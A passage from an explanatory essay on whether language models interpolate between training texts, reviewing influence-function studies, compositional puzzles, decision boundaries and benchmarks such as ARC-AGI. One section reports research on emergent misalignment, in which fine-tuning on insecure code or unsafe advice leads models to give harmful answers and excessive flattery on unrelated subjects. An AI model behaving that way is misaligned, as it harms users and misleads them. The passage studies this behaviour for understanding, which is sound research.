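Conway's Game of Life is a clearer test because the program is known and very short. The game is played on a grid of live and dead cells. A cell is alive at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, or if it is alive itself and exactly two of them are. Let s be twice the number of live neighbours, plus 1 if the cell itself is alive. The cell is then alive at the next step when s is 5, 6 or 7, and four ReLUs compute this exactly:

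max(0, s − 4) − max(0, s − 5) − max(0, s − 7) + max(0, s − 8).

A small convolutional network can apply this formula to every cell and repeat it to predict further steps. According to *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, Springer and Kenyon trained such networks on more than a million random examples, but the networks did not learn the exact rule. The smallest architecture could not learn to predict even two steps ahead. Networks with more filters than necessary did better, but the number of extra filters needed grew very quickly with the number of steps predicted. Springer and Kenyon suggest that training succeeds only when some of the starting weights happen to be close to a solution, which is more likely in a larger network.

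This is good evidence that gradient descent can fail to find a short program that the network could represent. It is weaker evidence about large networks, which have many more chances of starting near a solution.

The post's stronger conclusion is that training will very rarely find the true rule, because infinitely many functions with different inner workings fit any data set. But Nanda and colleagues' networks consistently found the correct way to fill in the missing part of their table, out of about 10^18,350 possibilities. The post also implies that the original work on grokking left out division, but division modulo 97 is that work's main example.

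Networks can also learn something between a rule and a list of memorised answers, as the networks described earlier did when they combined a linear feature with memorised exceptions. The 2026 sequence models that failed at modular arithmetic on longer sequences cannot have learned a general step-by-step program. Even the addition network combined part of the rule with memorised answers for thousands of training steps. Its training accuracy was perfect for almost all of that time, and the mixture became visible only when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies.

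## Do language models interpolate between their training texts?

The addition network had only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers could check every answer and find the training examples closest to each input. This is much harder with language models, which take a text split into tokens and give a probability for each possible next token. Developers train them on more text than anyone could read and often keep that text secret, so people who say these models interpolate can seldom show which training texts a model is interpolating between.

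### The claim and a reply

The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co*, describes trained networks as "extremely flexible interpolation functions" from a string of words to the words that follow. He estimates that once a string is twenty words long, the chance that anybody has written it before is below 0.1%, unless it is a quotation, a cliché or boilerplate. So a model can seldom look up a continuation and has to construct one from other texts. His subtitle calls the models kernel smoothers, which predict by averaging the labels of nearby examples. But he doesn't define "nearby", and he thinks most of what needs explaining is how the models interpolate.

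Jeremy Howard, who teaches the online machine-learning course fast.ai, made a stronger claim on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in March 2026. He said that language models are good at combining what they have learned but cannot extrapolate outside their training data, and that their answers suddenly become very poor when a task falls outside it. He added that the data are so vast, and there are so many ways to interpolate within them, that nobody yet knows the limits.

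One of his examples was a C compiler that Anthropic's model Claude wrote in the programming language Rust. The training data contained many copies of existing C compilers, so Howard considered the result a translation of known designs into Rust. He pointed out that Claude's compiler repeats an unusual design choice from LLVM, a widely used compiler project, and that LLVM's creator now regards that choice as a mistake. This is good evidence that Claude drew on LLVM, but one shared choice can't show how Claude produced the rest of the compiler.

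Howard also compared language models to curves that veer off wildly beyond the data. High-degree polynomials do this, but ReLU networks usually continue in straight lines, so the comparison proves little.

In an online discussion of the interview, a commenter asked what would count as outside the training data. Howard accepts that models can combine features that never occurred together in training. If "inside" covers everything anyone has written and every recombination of it, at any level of abstraction, it is hard to name a task that lies outside. Saying that a model failed because the task was outside its training data then explains nothing, unless one can use the idea to predict failures in advance. The commenter thought that models usually fail because they don't know enough about what the user wants, which one can test by supplying the missing information and asking again.

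Another commenter added that any real task resembles the training data in some respects and differs in others, so it is rarely possible to tell from a single failure what caused it. A third suggested testing small changes to simple tasks, such as rearranging the alphabet in letter puzzles. In such tests, researchers at least know beforehand what is new.

### What could "near" and "smooth" mean for text?

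A pixel can become slightly brighter, but there is no continuous range of values between the words "safe" and "toxic". The number of words in which two texts differ is also a poor guide to how much their meanings differ. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" differ by one word, whereas "This medicine does no harm" shares no words with the first sentence and means nearly the same. DeLong's example is a request for the web address of a scanned book, where one wrong character can make the answer useless. A good language model has to respond strongly to some tiny edits and hardly at all to some large ones, so smoothness with respect to the size of an edit would be a fault.

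As in the addition network, the first layer turns each token into a list of numbers, and researchers can measure how steeply the output changes with those numbers. But most points between two tokens' lists correspond to no text. The output probabilities vary continuously with the numbers, while the model writes text by choosing separate tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 51% and 49%, a slight change can reverse which is more likely, and all the text that follows may differ.

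The prediction that nearby examples determine the answer therefore depends on how one measures similarity between texts. Two texts can share words, grammatical structure or a method of solving a problem, or they can produce similar activity inside a network. Texts that are similar by one measure are often dissimilar by another. Searches for the training texts that affect an answer show which kinds of similarity matter.

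### Which documents shape an answer?

Influence functions are a data attribution method that estimates the effect of removing one training text without retraining. If f is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, removing text i from N texts changes it by about

(1/N) qᵀH⁻¹g_i.

Here q is the gradient of f with respect to the weights, g_i is the gradient of the loss on text i, and H is the table of second derivatives of the average loss. Suppose a model has a single weight w, the labels are 1, 2 and 6, and the loss for a label y is ½(w − y)². The best w is 3. The formula predicts that removing the label 6 lowers w by 1, but it actually falls by 1.5. With a thousand labels, the prediction would be off by about 0.1%. For a large network nobody can compute H exactly, so researchers approximate it.

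In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied the method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They sampled 5 million 512-token documents from the training data and ranked them by influence on the models' answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions required doing two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation. The table gives the share of questions for which the 500 most influential documents contained the answer.

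| Model | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

The sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but Ruis and colleagues found them in documents that ranked below the top 500. The influential documents more often showed how to solve that type of problem. For the slope questions, the top 100 included documents with the method in code or mathematics for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One of these documents was a JavaScript function containing the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁).

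A document that influenced the model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to other slope questions with different numbers. Most factual questions showed no such correlation, and neither did most control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. However, the layout of the written steps seemed to explain some of the correlation.

This is evidence against the models piecing together stored answers. It fits interpolation only if "near" means "solved by the same method". Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may instead rely on documents so rare that the sample missed them. They think this unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so relevant. They also left out the fine-tuning data, the smaller data sets developers use to continue training a model.

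A more serious doubt is whether influence functions find the right documents. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. For test items that only the model trained with those sentences got right, they checked whether influence functions ranked the sentences among the ten most influential.

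For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, although an ordinary search by shared words found relevant sentences every time. For facts, the figure was at most 35% with one text collection and 26% with Wikipedia. With the most consistent method, two-thirds of the top Wikipedia sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France.

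So an answer missing from Ruis and colleagues' top 500 may still have had an effect. The contrast between factual and reasoning questions is more informative, because both went through the same procedure. Sindlinger and colleagues tested much smaller models, with one training run per setting, so the error rates may differ for large ones.

Retraining gives firmer evidence. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained five models of about 67 million weights on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. They tested 15 grammatical constructions with pairs of sentences such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and its ungrammatical counterpart ending in "herself". For each construction, they set aside the sentences that contained it directly, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest and trained again. Accuracy on new pairs fell by a median of about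 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

The damage was also larger than when they removed the 60,000 sentences with the most similar vocabulary. The nearest sentences, with nearness defined beforehand as shared words, therefore did not matter most, and this comparison is close to the deletion test that the second prediction requires. The influential sentences were only 1.15 to 1.33 times as similar in vocabulary as random ones, but they met parts of the construction's grammatical definition a median of 4.7 times as often. Removing the sentences that supported one construction barely affected the others, with a median loss of 0.3 points.

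Dai and colleagues chose the influential sentences for their expected effect, so it isn't surprising that removing them did more harm. The more useful result is what those sentences had in common. The largest drops also tended to occur in constructions that the models had not learned well in the first place.

Language models can also benefit from training on data unlike the text they are meant to learn. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learned language, code and mathematics better if they first trained on abstract data generated by simple procedures.

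### New combinations of familiar steps

Testing Howard's claim about failure outside the training data requires knowing exactly what a model was trained on. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models from scratch for *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (In chain of thought, a model writes intermediate steps before its answer.) The models learned letter puzzles built from two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. Each puzzle applies two operations in a row.

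The models solved every puzzle that used a combination they had trained on. The researchers then left out one combination, moving the first letter to the end twice, which turns APPLE into PLEAP, and trained on the other three. The models wrote every intermediate step correctly, but only 0.01% of their final answers were right. When a model had trained on the two different operations in only one order and had to do them in reverse, its final answers were all correct, because the order doesn't change the result, but its intermediate steps were all wrong. Zhao, Tan and colleagues conclude that the models followed the most similar combination in their training data.

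Changing the length caused similar failures. Models trained on four-letter strings could not solve puzzles with three or five letters, and often added or dropped letters to reach four.

These results fit the prediction that accuracy falls with distance from the training data. The first models were small and had seen only letter puzzles, so Zhao, Tan and colleagues also trained models with up to 3 billion weights from scratch, and fine-tuned two existing language models, with 8 billion and 14 billion weights, on the same puzzles. All of these models showed similar trends.

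The main weakness may be the lack of variety in the training data rather than size. The data contained many letter strings but only three combinations of operations, which do little to teach a model that any two operations can follow each other. The networks that had seen three of the four sign combinations for x₁x₂ had the same problem, and more examples of those three would not have helped. An existing model fine-tuned on the same three combinations of operations may also learn only those three. Training a model on hundreds of operations in many orders would be a fairer test of whether models can learn to combine steps in general.

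When further training included the missing combination, the models quickly began to solve it, even though it made up only about 15 in every 100,000 examples. The models generalised easily to new strings but badly to new combinations, so a single measure of distance from the training data would not describe both kinds of generalisation.

Like the guarantee that Raginsky and Recht describe, their theorem adds a term for how much the new data differ from the training data. For a combination that never occurs in training, that term is twice the largest possible loss, so the theorem allows any result from complete failure to complete success.

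### Boundaries learned from a prompt

Language models can also learn from examples in their input while their weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) used this to map a model's decisions. Each prompt listed up to 256 points in a plane, written as pairs of numbers with a label such as "Foo" or "Bar", and asked for the label of a new point. They repeated this for about 2,500 new points on a grid and plotted where the answer changed.

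Language models with between 1.3 billion and 13 billion weights produced ragged boundaries and scattered patches of the wrong label, even when a straight line separated the two classes. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, also had fragmented regions. More examples raised accuracy without making the boundary smoother, and shuffling the examples or renaming the labels changed the boundary. Standard classifiers, including a small ordinary neural network, drew smooth boundaries on the same task.

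This is the most direct evidence against smoothness in language models, but part of the raggedness may come from near ties between labels. In one model, storing the weights less precisely mainly changed the answers where both labels had a probability of about 50%. As with image classifiers, a change of answer when two labels have almost equal scores is weak evidence that the function is steep.

The format probably matters too. To a language model, 39 and 40 are different strings of symbols, and it must learn that they are close in value. In line with this, fine-tuning on 1,000 artificial classification tasks made the boundaries much smoother when it changed the attention layers or the layers that read the numbers, but not when it changed only the output layer. After fine-tuning on straight-line tasks alone, one model also drew smoother boundaries on curved tasks and on tasks with three or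 four classes. Small transformers trained from scratch for such tasks also learned smooth boundaries, so the architecture does not prevent them.

These maps are from 2024 and may not describe current models. They also cover only choices between a few labels. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) notes that such classification tasks do not extend to the general case, in which a model writes free text.

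### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training on one subject can change a language model's answers about unrelated subjects, which would hardly change if training were local. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes an example that Betley and colleagues found in 2025. They fine-tuned a safety-trained model on computer code with security flaws, and afterwards it sometimes gave harmful answers to general remarks such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and later work produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical and financial advice.

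The misalignment may arise because fine-tuning erases some of the earlier safety training, in which case nothing has spread from the new examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found some support for this when they trained models on chemistry answers from an online forum. Even the answers with the most votes caused some misalignment. But the answers with the most negative votes caused more, so the content of the examples matters too.

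Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far the effect spreads. They fine-tuned five models with between 7 billion and 14 billion weights on unsafe advice about one subject, such as medicine, and counted unsafe answers on that subject and on others, such as home repairs. To compare the two rates, they converted each to a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of the curve lies. In each pair of subjects, the z-scores fell close to a straight line,

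z_other = α + β z_trained.

Suppose α is −1 and β is 0.5. If 84% of the answers on the trained subject are unsafe, z_trained is 1 and z_other is −0.5, so 31% of the answers on the other subject are unsafe. If the rate on the trained subject rises to 98%, the rate on the other subject rises to 50%.

The lines explained at least 90% of the variation in each of the 14 pairs reported together, 10 for unsafe advice and 4 for excessive flattery. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, with a median of 67% for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery. Changing the learning rate or weight decay mostly moved a model along its line, so these changes reduced the spread only by weakening what the model learned about the trained subject.

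Training different layers did change the slope. For medical advice and home repairs, β was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. The training examples and test questions were the same in both cases, so the distance between texts cannot by itself determine how far the learned behavior generalizes. For flattery, the slope was about 1 whichever layers were trained, and the model behaved on other subjects as it did on the trained one.

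Someone who thinks the network interpolates could reply that medical advice and home repairs are close together inside it, since both are requests for advice. Researchers can test this by recording the network's activity before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues did so and found that the activity produced by a test question predicted 20–50% of the variation in how harmless the answers were after fine-tuning. When a test question's activity overlapped more with that of the training questions, fine-tuning also tended to shift the two in more similar directions.

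*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports an intervention that used unrelated web text to bring a model's behaviour in one context closer to its default behaviour. The effects of later fine-tuning in that context then spread more widely. Nearness in a space fixed beforehand therefore helps predict generalisation, although much of the variation remains unexplained.

This kind of generalisation can also produce mistakes. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) studies wrong answers caused by irrelevant text in the prompt and concludes that models first predict an abstract class and then an instance of it. It describes the results as not purely memorised, but not necessarily reliable either.

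### Puzzles and problems built to be new

Some tests are designed so that memorised answers don't help. In ARC-AGI, a series that began with a test by François Chollet, each puzzle shows a few coloured grids and their transformed versions. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. On the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation measured 3.0% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 and 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, so the first score was not a permanent limit of language models.

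A model that scores 92.5% on unfamiliar puzzles can't be doing so by copying whole answers from memory. But we can't tell from the score how it finds new answers, because at least three things besides the network's original training could contribute.

- Reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers that pass a check. A developer can generate large numbers of similar puzzles with known answers, which brings the test closer to the training data.
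- Search lets a system try many rules and keep one that fits all the examples. If each attempt has a 1% chance of finding the right rule, 500 independent attempts find it with a probability of over 99%.
- Tools let the model write a program and run it. A model that has seen y = x² only between −5 and 5 can write "multiply x by itself", a program it has met many times, and get exactly 225 at x = 15.

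In the last example, the whole system extrapolates perfectly even if the network only recombined familiar code. Testing the system therefore can't show whether the function the network computes is a smooth interpolation. The system may also be able to do things that the network can't do in one step.

Open mathematical problems are a stronger test, because a model has no complete solution to copy unless somebody published one that others overlooked. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had solved 2 of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, within a fixed budget. The 66 failures are weak evidence for Howard's limit, since mathematicians had not solved those problems either, and a larger budget might have produced more solutions.

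The two successes do not refute him either. Howard said mathematicians had told him that models solve such problems by combining closely related ideas that people had already worked out. But another commenter on the interview observed that human inventions also tend to combine a few existing ideas, which helps explain why several groups often arrive at the same invention almost simultaneously. To test Howard's version, mathematicians would have to judge which problems known methods could solve before any model attempted them. If models then solved those problems and the rest equally often, allowing for difficulty, his distinction would have no predictive value.
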